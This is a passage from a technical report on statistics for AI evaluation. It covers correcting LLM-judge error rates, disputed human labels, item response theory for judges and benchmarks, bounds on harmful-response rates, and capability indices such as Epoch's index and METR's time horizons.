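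| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was low for both, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma 3. Together, these rates give a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

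PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but made its lead about three times too large. This error may come from the calibration sample rather than the judge. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the 239 calibration questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled calibration answers when judges are this weak, so it reproduced the larger lead.

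On the mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant for either judge. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a low J or a large difference in J as a warning, but does not treat a high J or a small difference as proof that shared calibration is safe.

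The same mistake can occur in a safety test with a much better judge. Suppose models A and B both have a true harmful-response rate of 2%, but the judge's specificity is 95% on A's responses and 97% on B's. If the evaluator uses B's error rates to correct both scores, A's corrected rate is 4.3% and B's is 2.0%. A calibration set with 100 harmless responses from each model probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 2-point difference in specificity would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

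### Judge error across models, tests and harm categories

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-verified labels to examine whether a safety judge's error rates stay constant. The labeled responses came from four open-weight models given 100 HarmBench requests in five kinds of test. People rated each response from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful request, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

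An automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of these responses, but people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then evaluated four other judges on 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and test. The judges' average accuracy, which the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

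Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and test. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of test, so moving the judge's cut-off would not have solved the problem.

Accuracy also varied between categories of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose those requests by the judges' measured accuracy on them. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

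On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 57% means a J of 0.14. A Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it would multiply any error in the judged rate by about seven. An evaluator who calibrated the judge on one model or one kind of test and applied the result to another would also add the sort of bias that Fiedler found.

These figures come from difficult material, because StrongREJECT had already filtered out the plain refusals. Judges seldom get refusals wrong, and refusals dominate most safety tests, so J would be higher on a full set of responses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed as harmless, so the study cannot show how much harm that judge missed. The four judges are also older, specialised safety models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on the 185 responses in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate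 LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. The evidence that error rates vary with the material is more useful to an evaluator than the figure of 57%.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. Its judge disagreed with human labels on 112 of 900 texts from nine models, and in 58 of those cases it labeled a harmless text hateful. These false positives made up most of the disagreements for one model, OPT.

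If the judge's errors depend on a measurable feature such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. This requires labels for every group, and it removes the bias only if the evaluator has identified the right feature.

### Gold labels that people dispute

All these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the label or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave the problem of noisy labels in subjective tasks, such as safety, to future work.

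When harm is rare, a small rate of human error can greatly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose people catch every harmful response in the example but wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. They would then label 3.0% of responses as harmful instead of 2.0%, and both PPI and Rogan-Gladen would estimate 3.0%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the human ones, its apparent sensitivity falls from 90% to 61%, because it correctly passes most of the responses that people mislabelled, which count as misses. The correction estimates how the labellers would have labelled the whole test set, so more labels from the same people make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 2%.

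Mistakes that the judge shares with the human labelers are harder to notice. If both mistake an alarming tone for harmful content, the judge looks accurate on the calibration set, and the correction leaves the error in place.

Human annotators can disagree substantially even with detailed instructions. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators a long written definition of each harm category and had them label 392 HarmBench conversations. When labeling whether a conversation showed an intent to cause or obtain harm, three annotators disagreed on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime, 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech. These labels concern intent rather than how harmful the response was, but they suggest that a correction could be much more trustworthy for some categories than for others.

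Some of that disagreement was error. Annotators put conversations under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of assessing each category separately, or they reacted to alarming words without applying the written rules. Three language models given the same definitions disagreed on only 84 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda propose using such models to produce the gold labels. However, a judge calibrated against similar models could share their mistakes, and the calibration set would not show it.

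More careful annotators can't resolve every disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. Its examples include toxic language and threats to physical safety. For such items, the harmful-response rate depends on the rule for settling disagreements. If 1% of responses are called harmful by all three annotators, 2% by at least two, and 4% by at least one, then the correct target is 1% under a unanimity rule, 2% under a majority rule, and 4% if one harmful rating is enough. The evaluator has to choose the rule before correcting the judge.

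## Modelling judges as raters with item response theory

Judges that score harm on a scale can differ in several ways that a single calibration figure may not show. They may differ in how harmful a response must be to score a 4, in how sharply they separate similar responses, or in which criteria they apply strictly. Item response theory estimates these differences from the scores, along with a level of harm for each response. Educational testers developed it to compare pupils who had answered different questions.

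### Thresholds and discrimination on a harm scale

Suppose a judge scores harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The graded response model assumes that each response has a level of harm θ on a continuous scale, and that the judge forms a noisy impression of it. The score depends on how many thresholds the impression passes:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the level of harm at which the judge is as likely to give a score of k or higher as a score below k. The discrimination α is higher when the judge's impression is less noisy. The table shows two judges scoring a response with θ = 0.5. Both have thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2 for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5.

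| Discrimination | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 32% |

The judge with low discrimination gives this moderately harmful response one of the two extreme scores almost two thirds of the time.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, uses a scale like this and counts scores of 2 or more as harmful. Its judge flagged at least 91.5% of the conversations that experts called harmful, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39. The low kappa may be because the judge's threshold for a 2 is lower than the experts' threshold for harm. If so, raising the cut-off to 3 might help more than replacing the judge.

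### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model puts several judges and criteria on one scale. For a harm scale, it can be written as

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ + s − δ − τₖ

The judge's severity is s. The criterion's difficulty is δ, so "calls for killing" would have a higher δ than "is insulting". The step τₖ is how much harder it is to reach score k from the score below. All of these are in logits, the units of log-odds.

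A judge that is 1 logit stricter has 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. For a yes-or-no verdict, this raises the chance of flagging a borderline response from 50% to 73%, but raises the chance of flagging a clear refusal only from 1% to 2.7%.

Researchers who study essay marking subtract the severity term s because a strict marker gives lower marks. Some hate-speech researchers also subtract it, so the raters they call "severe" flag less content. In this report, severity always means strictness.

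The basic Rasch model gives every judge the same discrimination. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a version with a separate discrimination term for each rater.

*GIM* (2026), a capability test with five judges, shows how leaving judge severity out of the item response model can bias ability estimates. The judges' severities differed by up to 1.10 logits, about a third of the range between the weakest and strongest tested models. When one judge's scores set the item difficulties and another judge scored the tested models, the ability estimates were off by up to 0.36 logits. Including severity cut the bias to 0.06 logits or less. The correction works only for those five judges, and a new judge must rescore the items before an evaluator can use it interchangeably with them.

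### Reliable image judges that depend on wording

Choi and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a graded response model to the scores from each of seven judges. The judges scored summaries, chat responses and generated images. Each judge used an original instruction and three slightly edited versions of it. The four versions each had their own discrimination and thresholds but shared one θ for each sample, which here stands for quality instead of harm.

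To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the samples that received the same score under one version of the instruction and calculated the variance of θ within each group. They averaged these variances for each version, then divided the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. They consider the result, C_V, acceptable below 0.1. Their second measure is marginal reliability:

marginal reliability = Var(estimated θ) / (Var(estimated θ) + average squared uncertainty of θ)

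The two measures can disagree sharply:

| Material and criterion | Judge | C_V | Marginal reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, match to the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Images, match to the request | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | Qwen3-235B | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.91 |

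Across the image tasks, marginal reliability ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 and C_V from 0.16 to 1.32. Both can be high because each version has its own thresholds, which absorb a consistent wording effect so that it does not count as uncertainty about θ. The image scores also had almost no correlation with human scores, so high marginal reliability did not show that the judges measured the same thing as the human raters.

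Detailed definitions of the criteria reduced the average C_V on chat responses from 0.22 to 0.16. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the average further (0.17), and it more than doubled the C_V for GPT-4o-mini.

### What the 0.7 threshold leaves out

Choi and colleagues take a marginal reliability under 0.7 to suggest that a model is basically unfit for judging. But, as Zhu objects, reliability also depends on how varied the samples are. If nearly all the summaries were factually consistent, even an accurate judge would have few differences to detect, which could explain some of the low values in the table.

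The rating scale also affects reliability. GPT-4o's marginal reliability for the naturalness of chat responses was 0.57 on a 3-point scale and 0.95 on a 5-point scale. Across the seven judges and the three criteria tested on both scales, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.93. The judges were the same on both scales, so a fundamental lack of capability can't explain the lower figures. The 3-point instructions also gave conflicting score ranges, which may have contributed to the difference.

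C_V also has a weakness. If a reworded instruction moves every 2 to a 3 and every 3 to a 4, the same samples still share a score, so C_V stays the same even though more responses may now reach a harm cut-off.

Zhu accepts that varying the instruction identifies the judge's contribution, and evaluators can see that contribution in the thresholds. Suppose a judge's threshold for a 6 on the 0 to 10 harm scale is 1.55 under one wording and 1.25 under another. If the responses' underlying harmfulness, θ, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 6% of responses lie above 1.55 and 11% above 1.25. Comparing these percentages shows the effect of the wording without a reliability cut-off.

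The fitted θ values can't show whether one judge is stricter than another. The model centres θ near zero for each judge, so a judge that is strict with every sample has different thresholds but a similar distribution of θ. Comparing severity requires a joint model or a common human reference.

### Essay judges that repeat their own errors

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* used a human reference. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, with total scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

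Of twelve judges, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. Their correlations with the human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the most lenient and strictest of eleven judges was 15 to 33%. Larger groups tend to have a wider range of severity, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the trained raters.

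Most judges scored consistently across repeated runs. Nine reached a dependability coefficient of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained person.

Subtracting each judge's average bias, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

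Severity also varied with essay quality. Judges were stricter with strong essays than with weak ones on two English sets, but the pattern reversed on another set. A single correction for each judge can't remove this error. A harm judge could be too strict with mild responses and too lenient with extreme ones, and its average severity would still look normal.

### Halo between criteria

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences its scores on separate criteria. For example, a safety judge might score an alarming response high for both illegality and emotional harm, even if only one applies.

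In the planned comparison, judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays while the people had scored English ones. When Sunkavalli had judges score the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the stronger halo. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

Asking a judge about each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiment for this reason. Separate calls cost more and can also change a judge's severity, so judges need recalibrating after the switch.

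### Changes between judge versions

Severity can also change when a provider replaces a judge with a newer version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Portuguese essays:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
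| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The direction varied even within the Sonnet family, so an evaluator can't predict it from the previous update. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see an apparent decline of 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well. A safety evaluator could mistake a similar shift in the judge for a change in the tested model.

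Agreement with human scores also changed clearly in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity but not agreement. All the judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed.

Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the study's account partway through, so evaluators can't count on having the old judge available for comparison. If they keep the old responses, they can have the new judge score both the old and new ones.

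### Hate speech on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the Rasch model to a task closer to safety. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. Nine language models rated comments on the same items. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated how readily each language model flagged hateful content.

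All nine models flagged more readily than the median human rater. GPT-5.4 flagged least readily and Llama 3.3 70B most readily. The gap between them was 1.09 logits, so Llama had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52). If safety judges follow the same pattern, replacing one with a more capable model could lower the measured harmful-response rate even if the tested model hasn't changed.

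Overall severity hid differences between the questions. The language models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but generally identified dehumanisation, violence or genocide less readily. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and language models found it violent, but 75% of humans said it called for genocide, compared with 11% of language models.

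The five-point answer scales also worked poorly for the most severe items. Thresholds should rise as answers get stronger, but those for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is not the most likely one at any level of hatefulness. This problem was not visible in the agreement between the language models, whose Krippendorff's alpha for violence was 0.76. Merging answers can repair such a scale, and the human answers for genocide had already been reduced to two in the collection.

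Reversing the question order made most language models flag less. The effect was clear for four of them and largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by about 46%. Asking the questions one at a time increased MiniMax M2.5's tendency to flag by 0.63 logits, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

The judges' severity also depended on the group a comment targeted. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The same judge could therefore have a different average severity on a safety test with a different mix of targeted groups.

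### When harm is more than one trait

Both models give each response a single level of harm, although judges may reasonably weigh different kinds of harm differently.

Suppose a judge is 1 logit too strict on defamation and 1 logit too lenient on weapons. On a test with equal numbers of both, its average severity is zero. On a test where 80% of responses concern weapons, its average severity is −0.6 logits. A correction estimated on the balanced test would not remove this leniency. The single θ would also mix two kinds of harm in proportions that depend on the prompts.

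*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, gives indirect evidence that one trait is not enough. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, while three factors explained 77%. A benchmark for excessive refusals fell at the opposite end of one factor from HarmBench, so a model that improved on one benchmark would tend to do worse on the other. These factors describe the tested models, not the harm in individual responses, but they make a general safety score hard to interpret.

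An evaluator can fit separate models for different kinds of harm or use a multidimensional model with several θ values per response. Both approaches need more data for each kind of harm. Even within one category, judges can disagree about particular responses. Messing found that, in single verdicts, this disagreement was much larger than the differences in judges' severity, so subtracting a severity estimate from each judge's scores would leave most of the disagreement.

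The remaining disagreement may also fall on different cases for judges and people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and language model ratings of 1,600 summaries, and measured difficulty by how far ratings fell from each Rasch model's predictions. With three experts and the seven largest judges, the human and judge estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. In the full panels, judges had relatively more difficulty with factual consistency, and people with coherence.

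Noise probably explains some of the low correlation in difficulty, because each difficulty measure used only three expert ratings. Still, an evaluator who has people review only the responses that people usually find hard could miss many of the judge's errors.

### Independent scores, enough data and a human reference

The models also assume local independence, meaning that the remaining errors are unrelated once the models account for θ, severity and the other terms. Halo violates this assumption when a judge scores every criterion in one call. In the essay study, the infit statistic compared the judges' leftover variation with the amount the model predicted. It should be near 1 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were too predictable. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a description and checked severity against simple averages.

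Near-identical instructions can cause the same problem. If a judge misreads an image for a reason unrelated to the wording, it will probably repeat the error under all four versions of Choi and colleagues' instructions. The item response model would then include the repeated error in its estimate of θ. If the four scores were exact copies, treating them as independent would make the standard error about half its proper size.

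Estimating severity also requires judges to score some of the same responses, because otherwise the model can't distinguish a strict judge from a more harmful batch of responses. With only two or three judges, an evaluator can estimate how severe each one is but learns little about how much other judges would vary.

High scores are rare in most safety tests, so the estimates of their thresholds are imprecise. If only four of 400 responses receive a 5, the standard error of the threshold for a 5 is about 0.5 logits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of HarmBench, raises a similar concern about using graded IRT models when few language models have been tested, because every extra threshold must be estimated from the same small group.

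Finally, the scale's zero point represents the human standard only if the scale is linked to human ratings. Without that link, software usually sets the judges' average severity to zero. If every judge is 1 logit too strict, their estimated severities still average zero, and the model fit doesn't reveal the error. Human scores on a shared set of responses can set the zero point, but only if people and judges interpret the criteria in the same way. In the hate-speech study, the language models already flagged genocide less than their overall severity predicted, so a single correction for overall severity would make them even less likely to identify it.

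## Precision at different levels of capability and risk

A single standard error for a whole benchmark can be misleading, because a test is precise only for models that pass some of its items and fail others. Item response theory gives a separate standard error for each level of ability. These standard errors apply to the tested model's estimated ability rather than to the score of a single response.

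### Item information

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a tested model passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's trait level, such as its programming skill or its tendency to respond safely. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises around b. In a safety test, a pass is a harmless response.

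The information from one item is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the result is almost certain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

If 100 items each have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, each item provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56 units of information about a model at level 0. The total is 56, so the standard error is 1/√56 = 0.13. A model at level 3 passes each item 98.9% of the time, so the total information is only 2.4 and the standard error is 0.64. The last column of the table shows the standard error if the evaluator spreads the difficulties evenly from −3 to 3.

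| Trait level | Expected score, equal difficulties | Standard error, equal difficulties | Standard error, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.28 |

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off, in which spreading a fixed number of questions over a wider range of difficulty gives less precision at any one level. High discrimination also narrows the range of levels measured precisely. If the 100 equally difficult items had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would rise to 0.20 at level 0 but fall to 0.47 at level 3.

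### Precise scores from a saturated test

On the percentage scale, the error changes in the opposite direction. The standard error of the score is 5 points for a model at level 0 and 1 point for a model at level 3. Both calculations are correct. Near the top of the scale, models with quite different abilities get almost the same score, so a precise score gives little information about ability.

A model at level 3 passes all 100 items about a third of the time. When it does, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate of its trait level θ is infinite, because a higher level always fits a perfect score slightly better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* avoids this by assuming that trait levels follow a normal distribution, but the estimate for a perfect score depends heavily on that assumption.

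Stanford AIMS Lab gives a reliability coefficient for each trait level:

reliability at θ = 1 − 1 / (information at θ × variance of θ between models)

If the variance between models is 1, the 100 equally difficult items have a reliability of 0.98 at level 0 and 0.59 at level 3. A benchmark tested on many older models can therefore have high overall reliability and still fail to distinguish the newest models from each other.

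### What zero harmful responses still allows

Safety tests have the same problem when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Two models could both give no harmful responses to 400 prompts even if their true rates were 0.01% and 0.5%.

If the true rate is r and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful response in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

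upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Responses, none harmful | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs nearly 3,000 responses if none are harmful, or about 4,740 if one is. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the bound for 400 responses to 0.92%.

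Related prompts weaken the evidence. In the first section's extreme case, 400 items carry only as much information as 40, and the bound rises to 7.2%. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker with a better method.

The judge can miss harmful responses too. If it flags none of 400 responses, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful responses is 0.83% at a sensitivity of 90% and 1.2% at a sensitivity of 60%. A judge that passed everything would also flag nothing, so an evaluator who reports zero should show that the judge can recognise harmful responses of the relevant kind.

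### Judge noise costs most near the ceiling

Judge errors make it harder for an item to separate models. The earlier formula for the expected judged rate implies that the chance that the judge passes a response rises more slowly with θ than the chance that the response is harmless. A two-parameter model fitted to the judge's verdicts will therefore usually give the item a lower discrimination.

The amount of information lost to judge errors depends on the trait level. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, as in the earlier correction example, and the evaluator knows both figures. On the 100 equally difficult items, the judge's errors remove 24% of the information at level 0, and the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.15. At level 3 they remove 78%, and the standard error rises from 0.64 to 1.37. A model at level 3 gives about one harmful response in 100,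 and the judge wrongly flags about three harmless ones, so most recorded failures are the judge's mistakes.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted its models to verdicts from string matching, classifiers and language model judges, with no separate term for judge error. Its item parameters, difficulty and discrimination, therefore describe each prompt together with its judge. A stricter judge would make the same prompts look harder, so an evaluator who changes the judge should re-estimate these parameters.

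### Choosing informative items

Evaluators can use item information to shorten a test. In adaptive testing, software estimates θ, gives the model the most informative remaining item at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to capability benchmarks. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends it from right-or-wrong answers to continuous scores and calculates the standard error from the summed information.

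*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested adaptive item selection on eight safety benchmarks. It estimated the item parameters from 75% of the tested models and checked the results on the other 25%. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. Using ten items cuts the cost by 97 to 99%. The advantage over random selection shrank to 4 to 21% with 25 items, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

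A ten-item test is still much less precise than a long one. Even if every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the ideal difficulty, the standard error is 0.42. As with the screened items described earlier, the raw failure rate on an adaptive safety test is not the model's harmful-response rate, so the evaluator has to estimate that rate from the fitted item response model.

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two ways to choose them. The first ranks items by their total information across a set of training models. The second repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the sum of those models' standard errors. The first method can favour items that are informative at the safety levels of most training models, leaving few informative items for an unusually safe or unsafe model.

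Both kinds of test depend on good estimates of the item parameters. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared information calculated from single best estimates with information averaged over the uncertainty in those estimates. The two item rankings had a correlation of +0.28 at the 25th percentile of model ability and −0.40 at the 75th, so for stronger models, items that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other.

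### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, an evaluator can add harder ones and place them all on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks this way. The scores of models that have taken several benchmarks show which ones are harder, and this links the scales.

Each benchmark has a logistic curve that gives the expected score at every value of the index. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep curve saturates quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range. The index therefore remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as some others are still difficult. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

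Epoch now obtains its intervals from a Bayesian model. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for all the abilities and difficulties together. From these, an analyst can calculate an interval for one AI model or the probability that one is ahead of another.

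*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit, adds human baselines and reports 80% intervals. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval is about a third narrower than a 95% one, so readers should check that the levels match before comparing the widths of two published intervals.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

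P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope of the model's success curve. Human time replaces estimated item difficulty.

METR obtains its intervals by resampling task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

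The intervals widen as a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is an extrapolation.

Resampling doesn't cover every source of error. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%.

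The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimates instead. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

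Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in estimated ability also produces a large error in the time horizon.

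In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

METR's update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks like these can still separate strong models, but an automatic check can't determine whether an attempt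 succeeded. Longer and harder tasks may therefore reduce one source of error but add disagreement among the people or judges who score them.

### Language models as test takers

Educational testers often have thousands of pupils to estimate item parameters from, while evaluators have at most a few hundred models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models in half, chose the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated their discrimination using the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their original discrimination. Assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

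Near an item's difficulty, the standard error is inversely proportional to discrimination. If the true discriminations are 68% of the estimates, the real standard error is about 1.5 times the reported one, and at 28% it is 3.6 times. An evaluator who selects the items that look most informative should therefore check the items' precision on models that were not used to select them.

Many of the models in that study are also related, and 36 of the 192 are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models that share training data or were derived from the same earlier model probably share unusual strengths and failures, so they provide less evidence about the items than the same number of unrelated models.

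A model may also have seen an item in training, which makes that item easier for it than its ability would predict. METR checked for this by removing its public tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks, which the model is unusually good at, so METR suspects that the small number of tasks caused the drop, rather than contamination.

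One score can also combine several abilities. Under the two-parameter model, a model with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each model and item a position in a shared space, and the distance between them affects the chance of success. In Epoch's results, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A narrow interval around the overall score would not show that reversal.

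New models and test items can change the scale itself. Epoch put Fable 5.1 at 164 in that comparison and at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The cause is unclear, but the two-point difference is as large as Astra's overall lead in the comparison. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that replacing tasks slightly changed what it was estimating. Evaluators can separate a change in the scale from a change in the models by rescoring older models whenever they update the test.

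### Precision at the decision threshold

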